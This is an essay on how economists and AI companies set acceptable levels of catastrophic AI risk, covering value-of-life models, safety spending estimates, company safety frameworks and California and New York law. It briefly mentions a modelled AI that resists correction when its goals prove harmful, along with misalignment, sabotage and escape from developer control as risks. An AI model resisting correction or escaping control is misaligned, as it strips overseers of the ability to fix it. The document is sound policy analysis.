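Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people can partly protect themselves against their own deaths by having children, who live on after them, but that this doesn't protect them against extinction. A VSL estimated from individual risks would therefore understate what people would give up to prevent extinction.

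Survey evidence on this is mixed. Lucius Caviola, Nadira Faber and a colleague tested Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. In a preliminary study, most people judged extinction very bad and wanted governments to spend money to prevent it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019). But the British Psychological Society reports that people tended to see extinction as far worse than any other outcome only when the researchers made them think about the long-term consequences. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to see it that way.

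An extra penalty for extinction is easy to add to Jones's model. If losing humanity is twice as bad as losing everyone's remaining welfare, the cutoff at a γ of 2 and 10% growth falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. If it is ten times as bad, the cutoff falls to 0.5%. The VSL can't be used to determine the right multiplier.

### Growiec and Prettner's far lower limits

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask nearly the same question as Jones and find that society should accept almost no risk. They consider an AI that takes over economic and political decisions and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. If its goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies immediately. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the highest tolerable probability of extinction is 0.28%, or about 1 in 360. With risk aversion of 2, it is about 1 in 87,000.

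These limits are far below Jones's even though the promised growth is three times as fast. The main reason is that Growiec and Prettner use a standard utility formula without the constant that Jones adjusts to match the VSL, so their model isn't calibrated to one. Their results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. At risk aversion of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For Jones's 40-year-old, the VSL would be almost $700 million.

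The last column below keeps their growth and discount rates but sets the value of a year of life to six years' consumption:

| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 7.8% |

With an ordinary VSL, the tolerable risk is nearly sixty times higher in the middle row and about 7,000 times higher in the bottom row. Someone might defend $700 million a person as the value of humanity's survival, much as Martin Weitzman wanted a higher value for civilisation than for individuals. Growiec and Prettner don't make that argument, and their figure is a by-product of how they scale utility. Their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends on a value of life that no wage or survey study supports.

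Their more lasting contribution is to consider disasters that come later. In Jones's model, the risk ends as soon as society adopts the AI. Growiec and Prettner also allow for an AI that starts with acceptable goals but resists correction when those goals turn out to be harmful. If this leads to extinction after 50 years, the tolerable probability in their main case is 1.2%, about four times the limit for immediate extinction. Certain extinction would be acceptable only if it were at least 196 years away. If the danger instead keeps rising with consumption and has no upper limit, they find that society should not adopt the AI at all. These numbers have the same problem of scale, but they show that a threshold has to specify a period as well as a probability.

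### Bostrom's calculation in years of life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion without any VSL. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligent AI could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, a launch raises life expectancy as long as

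(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk of universal death below 97%. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If the AI added only 20 years of life instead, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the AI safer. About 2.5% of people die in each year of delay, against 0.07% a year after a successful launch. If safety work reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, his equations imply launching once the risk has fallen to

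(0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + r)

A discount rate is added to the denominator. The results are:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Launch at a risk of | With a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% |
| 1% | 69% | 37% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

This applies the optimum rule to time instead of money. The acceptable risk is higher when safety improves more slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best choice under the undiscounted formula is to wait about nine years and then accept a 19% chance that everyone dies.

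In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is often to develop the AI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for instance by pushing the work into military programmes or less careful countries. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

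In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the viewpoint behind the calculation all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complete view.

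The calculation leaves out future generations and considers only the expected number of deaths. Bostrom notes that the risk could equally be the share of people who die. A project certain to kill 96% of humanity would then pass the simple test if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people who accept a risky operation for themselves would make that trade on behalf of everyone else.

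The best launch date differs even among people who share Bostrom's assumptions. He points out that old, ill or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. A patient with a year to live loses little if the launch goes wrong and may die if it is delayed, while a healthy child could wait decades for a safer launch. A single threshold has to favour some of these people over others, and averaging their life expectancies does not show that the rest have agreed to the risk.

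## Calculations of how much to spend on reducing catastrophic AI risk

Jones built his growth model to judge whether AI's benefits are worth the risk of extinction. His paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* assumes that companies will build the AI anyway and calculates how much income a country should give up to make it safer. It applies the same optimum rule, under which a country should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have made a similar calculation for a list of actual government programmes.

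### From Covid-19 to a share of GDP

Jones starts by comparing AI risk with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% to Americans. They gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to reduce that risk, mostly by staying at home. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones gives the comparison only limited weight, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

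The VSL gives a more direct figure. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

$10 million × 1% = $100,000 a person

which is more than a year's GDP per head, about $86,000. The sum is less strange than it looks, because the VSL covers all the years a person has left and GDP covers only one. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about 5% of income a year. But that is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it. Jones therefore derives a condition for the best share of income to spend, s:

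s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the VSL divided by a year's consumption, or $10 million ÷ $56,000 ≈ 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8%.

In the full model, effectiveness changes with the amount spent. Jones's baseline is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a decade. No amount of money can remove half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. So a year's GDP lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones notes in his August 2025 slides. He gives no weight to future generations. The best share is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Other assumptions give different answers:

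| Assumption changed from the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

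Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he chose, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

Those zeros arise because spending is worthwhile in the model only if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the number of years, the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and the value of removing that risk. At the baseline, the product is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, it would be 0.6, and if instead the initial risk were 0.1%, it would be 0.3. A zero can therefore mean that AI is very safe, or that it is dangerous and nobody knows how to make it safer, and a regulator would want to treat those cases very differently.

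The average share also depends on the ranges Jones uses, and rises to 20.7% when he raises the highest possible risk from 2% to 10%. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't name the right amount but that it was far above current spending, and suggested at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### A mismatch in the model's units

Jones's baseline answer is hard to reconcile with his own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would cost each American about $86,000 and lower their risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, a reduction worth $25,000 at a VSL of $10 million. The first dollars spent reduce risk the most in his model, but each buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so an analyst who applied the VSL to these figures would recommend spending nothing.

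The discrepancy comes from the length of the spending. The formula counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but sets it against only one year's loss of consumption. Charging for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten, so it takes ten times the risk to justify the same spending:

| Extinction risk over the decade | Share of GDP in Jones's model | Share with all ten years charged |
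|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With this correction, spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%, and more of the simulations would give an optimal spending level of zero. Very large sums are still justified if the risk is as high as many AI researchers think. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

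Smaller programmes could be worth funding at a lower risk if the first projects work better than the model assumes. Jones says in his slides that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. With 340 million Americans and a VSL of $10 million, that spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. The baseline assumptions imply that it would lower the risk by less than half that much. A well-chosen research programme might do better, but nobody has measured what such programmes achieve.

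### Why the remaining 0.67% is not an acceptable risk

At Jones's baseline optimum, a 0.67% chance of extinction remains. No amount of spending can remove 0.5 percentage points of that risk, and removing the other 0.17 points would cost more than it is worth in the model.

Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and never compares running the risk with avoiding it, so 0.67% should not be read as a threshold. If an AI carried a 50% chance of extinction and no safety measure had any effect, the best amount to spend on safety would be zero, and the remaining risk would be 50%. That result would show only that money spent on safety would be wasted, not whether the AI should be built.

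To judge whether a 0.67% risk is acceptable, an analyst has to compare building the AI with not building it, or with building it later. Jones's extinction cutoffs are based on the comparison with not building it, and most of them are above 0.67%. By other standards, 0.67% is too high. Over ten years, it gives each person a risk of death of about 1 in 1,500 a year, nearly seven times the limit that Britain sets for people living near a nuclear plant.

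### Shulman and Thornley's package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard US cost-benefit analysis to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give about a 17% chance of at least one such disaster over the century, or 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car crash.

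They propose a package of programmes for the US government to fund over a decade:

| Programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence, following the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176 billion |
| Monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |

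The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They judge that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the disaster would kill at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. The rest is arithmetic:

- lives saved: 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 on average
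- value at a VSL of $7 million: $1.27 trillion
- value after ten years of discounting at 7%: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and would break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose unfavourable figures. They use the lowest VSL in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021 and the highest discount rate that the White House then recommended, and they assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gains nothing until the end. They also leave out the benefits to foreigners and the benefits of preventing smaller disasters. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

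About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion, so their case doesn't rely on counting people not yet born. They argue that a democratic government could sustain a policy justified this way, whereas voters would reject one that demanded heavy sacrifices for future generations. The government can also count whatever voters would pay to protect those generations. At $5 a person, Americans would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

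AI accounts for only about 3% of the package's cost, so the calculation is of little use in deciding how much to spend on AI in particular. But it shows that a VSL can work for a catastrophe if the change in each person's risk is small. The package costs about $1,200 for each American and reduces each person's risk by 0.055 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,800, which is close to the risks for which economists have evidence.

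### Where the VSL stops working

In *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, Hammitt (2020) calculates how willingness to pay changes with the size of the risk reduction. In his example, a household with $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million faces a 1% chance of a death this year. It would pay $990 to cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, a little over $9,000 to cut it by 1 in 1,000, and about $48,000 to remove it entirely. A constant VSL implies that the household would pay $100,000 to remove the risk, which is more than twice as much and more than most households could pay.

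Hammitt finds even that last figure implausible, since the household would have to give up four-fifths of everything it has. Evidence on such large risks is scarce. In one survey he describes, Americans imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments. On average, they valued a better chance of a cure five times as much as an equal improvement in their chance of avoiding bankruptcy. People may therefore be ready to spend nearly everything on survival, in which case their willingness to pay would reflect their wealth more than how much they value their lives.

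*Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) makes the same kind of correction for a whole country. At a constant rate, avoiding a 0.81% death rate from Covid-19 would be worth 70.5% of a year's consumption. Allowing for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last reduces this to 41.3%. For a death rate of 0.44%, the correction reduces the share from 38% to 28%. If L is the share at the constant rate, the corrected share is L/(1 + L), which has the same form as Weitzman's formula for what society would pay to avoid its own destruction.

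The same reasoning gives willingness to accept, which moves in the opposite direction. Take a person who will consume $50,000 a year for 40 years, $2 million in all, and whose VSL is $10 million. Suppose that they can borrow against future income and that their risk aversion is 2. For an immediate risk of death p,

willingness to pay to remove it = $10 million × p/(1 + 5p)

willingness to accept it = $10 million × p/(1 − 6p)

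The 5 is the VSL divided by lifetime consumption. It becomes 6 in the second formula because a person who dies can't use the compensation.

| Risk of death | Willingness to pay | Constant VSL | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001 |
| 0.1% | $9,950 | $10,000 | $10,060 |
| 1% | $95,000 | $100,000 | $106,000 |
| 5% | $400,000 | $500,000 | $714,000 |
| 10% | $667,000 | $1 million | $2.5 million |
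| 15% | $857,000 | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| 20% | $1 million | $2 million | No sum is enough |
| 50% | $1.4 million | $5 million | No sum is enough |

Up to a risk of 0.1%, the amount the person would pay to avoid the risk and the amount they would demand to bear it are both within 1% of what a constant VSL implies. At 10%, they would demand nearly four times as much as they would pay. Above a risk of 1 in 6, no payment would be enough, because even unlimited wealth would make each year of their life only a fifth better. This cutoff depends on the assumed risk aversion, and with logarithmic utility there is no cutoff.

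The choice of measure depends on who has the right to decide. A government that spends tax money on reducing an existing danger can reasonably use willingness to pay. A developer that exposes people to a new danger is taking away safety they already had, so willingness to accept fits better. The choice would make almost no difference for a threshold of 1 in 100,000, but it matters a great deal for risks of 5% or 10%, like those in the survey Jones cites.

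### Whether the money would buy safety

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises Jones's paper for its boldness but questions most of its inputs. He points out that Covid-19 caused identifiable deaths and had a clear cost of response, whereas both the deaths and the cost are speculative for AI. He suggests climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, as another comparison. He also doubts the surveys of AI researchers, whose answers may reflect overconfidence or the wording of the questions.

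Jones treats the risk as one known probability. A cautious government that didn't trust any single estimate might instead plan for the worst plausible one, and would then usually spend more.

Lashkari's most serious doubt is whether a country can choose its safety spending separately from how fast it develops AI, since most proposed safety measures affect both. After hearing Jones's argument at a conference, the economist Joshua Gans went further, writing that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, making AI safer would mainly mean giving up some of its benefits, a loss that a research budget doesn't include.

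That would change the calculation, but slowing down could still be worthwhile. Companies keep most of the gains from racing ahead, while most of the risk falls on everyone else. Jones told Gilson that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races because it expects the others to race regardless. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Some protections also work without slowing AI. For example, the pathogen monitoring in Shulman and Thornley's package could limit the harm from an engineered virus, whether or not AI had helped to design it.

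Nobody can yet test how effective any of these measures would be. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds. This makes their guess easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

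Their argument for the biological programmes is better. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, a risk of 1% a year. Lowering that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the programmes cost. This argument is based on the record of past pandemics instead of forecasts of unprecedented ones, and there is no similar record for AI.

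### Average projects and marginal ones

Even if the whole package is worth its cost, some of its parts may not be. Suppose that half the money achieves 0.09 of the 0.1 points and the other half achieves 0.01. The second half would cost $200 billion and be worth about $65 billion, so the government should fund only the first. A proper analysis would test whether each programme is worth its cost, and then whether expanding it would be.

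Programmes can also make each other less useful. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first probability, and better monitoring might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second measure would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. Shulman and Thornley use this example to argue that spending far more than a cost-benefit test supports would bring little extra safety. Adding up the programmes' separate benefits would therefore also overstate their combined benefit.

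The result also depends on the size of the country. A country with a fifth of America's population and a VSL of $2 million would gain only about $37 billion from the same reduction in risk, so it would not pay $400 billion for it alone. If several countries shared the cost, a $1 trillion programme that is too expensive for the United States alone might be worthwhile, though each country would be tempted to let the others pay.

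### What governments pay now, and cheaper ways to save lives

Governments already spend a very small amount on protecting everyone from asteroid impacts. Chevalier (2025) estimates in *Existential AI risk* that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on deflecting asteroids, and that this lowered the chance of an impact devastating the country by about 1 in 80,000 over ten years. For 340 million people, that comes to about $750,000 per statistical life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

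Chevalier offers several explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of everyone's separate deaths, they may misjudge very small probabilities, or each country may hope that others will pay. The first would be a reason to use a lower value for AI. The others would mean that governments spend too little on asteroids as well, and an analyst who applied the $750,000 figure to AI would repeat the mistake. Indifference is not an obvious explanation, since only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA in a 2023 poll.

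Another objection is that the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. If people in every country are counted, the package would save at least five million lives on average, at about $80,000 each. The best charities in poor countries can save a life for roughly $5,000. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should therefore fund those charities first, as long as those charities can use more money.

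A programme passes a VSL test if the people it protects would consider it worth its cost, even if there are cheaper ways to save lives. But the US government also pays for other ways of keeping Americans alive, and US health analysts often apply a much stricter standard. If each year of healthy life is valued at $100,000, Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the benefit falls to $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the traditional figure of $50,000, the package as a whole fails, though they believe many of its programmes would still pass.

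## Acceptable risk in AI laboratories' frameworks and in law

Economists' calculations have had little visible effect on the rules AI companies follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, and California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules about such policies. None of these texts uses a VSL or sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. But some weigh harms against benefits, and others appear to put a price on life by listing deaths alongside dollar amounts.

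### Anthropic's comparison of risks and benefits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists four kinds of ability that trigger safeguards. The first is the ability to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third is the ability to sabotage important work entrusted to the model. The fourth is the ability to automate AI research or double the pace of AI progress. Depending on the threshold, Anthropic plans filters against dangerous requests, closer monitoring of its staff and models, or research into stronger security.

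The policy contains no probability. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in which it explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is a break-even test without numbers. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic counted as benefits not only what customers gain but also making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, the company still considered its models to pass a "societal cost-benefit test" after disclosing several safety lapses.

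Anthropic mostly grades the risks in words. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company reasons about this risk by multiplying the chance of misalignment by the harm that would follow and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Analysts who use a VSL start from the same kind of calculation. But the section headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describe severe, widespread and undetected misalignment as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low".

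Those words could mean very different numbers. US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for probabilities of 5% to 20%. Suppose that there is a 5% chance of hidden misalignment, that it would lead to a catastrophe in one case in 100, and that safeguards would prevent half of those catastrophes. The risk is then

5% × 1% × 50% = 1 in 4,000

"Very unlikely" could mean a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200,000. If a model is worth $100 billion and the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the break-even probability at a VSL of $13 million is about 1 in 13,000. The expected harm therefore exceeds the model's value at 1 in 1,000 but not at 1 in 200,000, so calling the catastrophe "very unlikely" doesn't establish whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

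### The end of Anthropic's unilateral pause commitment

Anthropic's policy used to be closer to a risk limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic never gave a number for "acceptable", but the promise applied however much a pause would cost. However, a footnote in the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

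On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy that removed this commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

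Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

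Cost-benefit analysis supports the change if a pause would leave the total risk unchanged, because the pause would then have only costs. The old promise could still have been useful, because rivals who knew that Anthropic would stop had less reason to hurry, and regulators could point to a leading company that had accepted a limit. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive. The blogger thezvi argues that companies should respect their thresholds even when a particular case seems harmless, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. The blogger accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule, but wants a much higher bar for changing a rule that a model is about to cross.

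*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold. Twenty days later, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic had already dropped its promise to hold models back, so the pause was voluntary and the company can end it whenever it likes.

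### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that could open new routes has "Critical" capability and needs safeguards during development too. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do, on the advice of an internal group.

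If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". A model reaches one of these levels if it would help people with low or medium resources make weapons of mass destruction, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm accounts for probability, so this definition is close to a risk threshold, but it doesn't quantify "severe". Before releasing a model that reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that it might not adopt some protections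 if others in the field did not adopt similar ones.

In its general AI principles, Google promised in 2018 to proceed with risky applications only where it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk threshold, though a very vague one. The threshold is stricter than a break-even test. If "substantially" means three to one and each life is valued at $13 million, a model worth $13 billion that might kill a million people could carry a risk of at most 1 in 3,000, instead of the 1 in 1,000 that a break-even test would allow.

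| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for safeguards | Four capability or usage thresholds | High or Critical capability in three areas | Critical capability levels |
| Highest acceptable probability | None | None | None |
| Role of benefits | Compared with risks in each Risk Report | None in the test for safeguards | Google's general principles |
| If a rival is less careful | No promise to delay in a close race | May relax requirements, publicly | May not adopt some protections |

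### Marginal risk and the race to release

All three companies allow arguments based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. This is the right quantity for a single decision, since a government that blocks one model can't prevent harm that people would do just as easily with another. But if every company reasons this way, the total risk can rise far above what any of them would accept.

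Suppose that four companies have equally capable models. Releasing the first would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. Each later release would add only 1 in 10,000, because attackers would already have a model to use. Under a limit of 1 in 5,000 for each model, the first company should hold back. But each company may expect another to go first and count its own marginal risk as 1 in 10,000. All four then release, and the total added risk is

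1/1,000 + 3 × 1/10,000 = 1.3 in 1,000

which is more than six times the limit. At a VSL of $13 million, the expected loss is $16.9 billion a year. The four companies together would have counted only $5.2 billion of it, because none of them took responsibility for being first.

With a fixed baseline, later releases by rivals don't make a threshold harder to reach. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in making biological weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Anthropic defines its threshold for new weapons relative to a world with only the best models of 2023. But Anthropic can still consider marginal risk when deciding whether to go ahead with a model that has crossed a threshold.

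The company has put some procedural checks on that argument. If the industry's total risk is high and marginal risk is a major factor in Anthropic's decision, it must publish a comparison with competitors. In that case, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must also both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls this candour a key aim of the reports.

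In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive makes the stronger claim that the company lowers total risk (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that careful developers spread good practice because competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. If so, Anthropic's marginal risk is negative, and a cost-benefit test would favour its work however dangerous its models were in absolute terms. Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so an outsider can't check which effect is larger. Amodei also rejects the comparison of AI to a dice throw with fixed odds, since developers' choices change the risk. That is a good reason to compare several ways of building a model, as the optimum rule does, rather than only comparing building it with not building it.

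### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they apply safeguards. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

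The Act's only guide to probability is the word "material". It doesn't specify what chance of such an incident is too high or require a developer to show that benefits exceed risks. A company that published a lax threshold and kept to it could comply. The Act is firmer on marginal risk. It excludes dangerous information only if people could already find it in public somewhere other than in an AI model, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model provides the same information.

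New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. In negligence cases, American judges often do this by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent, so a VSL could have entered the law this way. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act, including its definition of catastrophic risk, close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

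The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control. The criteria are normally tiers of model capability, to which companies may add estimates of risk. These estimates can be words such as "moderate", or a table that matches ranges of probability with ranges of damage in euros. Companies must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. But they choose the criteria themselves, so two signatories could accept very different risks and both follow the code.

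Anthropic keeps these legal definitions separate from its own policy, in which "catastrophic" means something like a threat to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. SB 53's threshold of 51 casualties is far lower.

### Dollars per casualty

Dividing the dollar figure in each definition by the number of people gives an implied amount per casualty:

| Text | People killed or badly injured | Damage | Dollars per person |
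|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |

The first two amounts fall within the range that HHS publishes for the VSL. OpenAI's wording is too loose to give a precise ratio. With 2,000 to 9,000 people and $200 billion to $900 billion, the ratio could be from $22 million to $450 million per person.

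Three features of SB 53's definitions count against the reading that California values a life at $20 million. The first is that the Act doesn't combine deaths and damage. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of its limits. If the Act valued each death at $20 million, the losses would total $1.7 billion, well above its $1 billion limit.

The definitions also count a serious injury the same as a death, whereas the Department of Transportation values a serious injury at about a tenth of a death. Either 51 serious injuries or 51 deaths would meet the threshold, but the department would currently value the injuries at roughly $76 million and the deaths at about $720 million.

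Third, when New York lowered its threshold from 100 people to 50 and left the $1 billion unchanged, the implied value per person doubled. New York made the change to match California's law, not to express a new view of what life is worth. Legislators choose round numbers to mark an event as very serious, and either the number of people or the dollar amount can do that alone.

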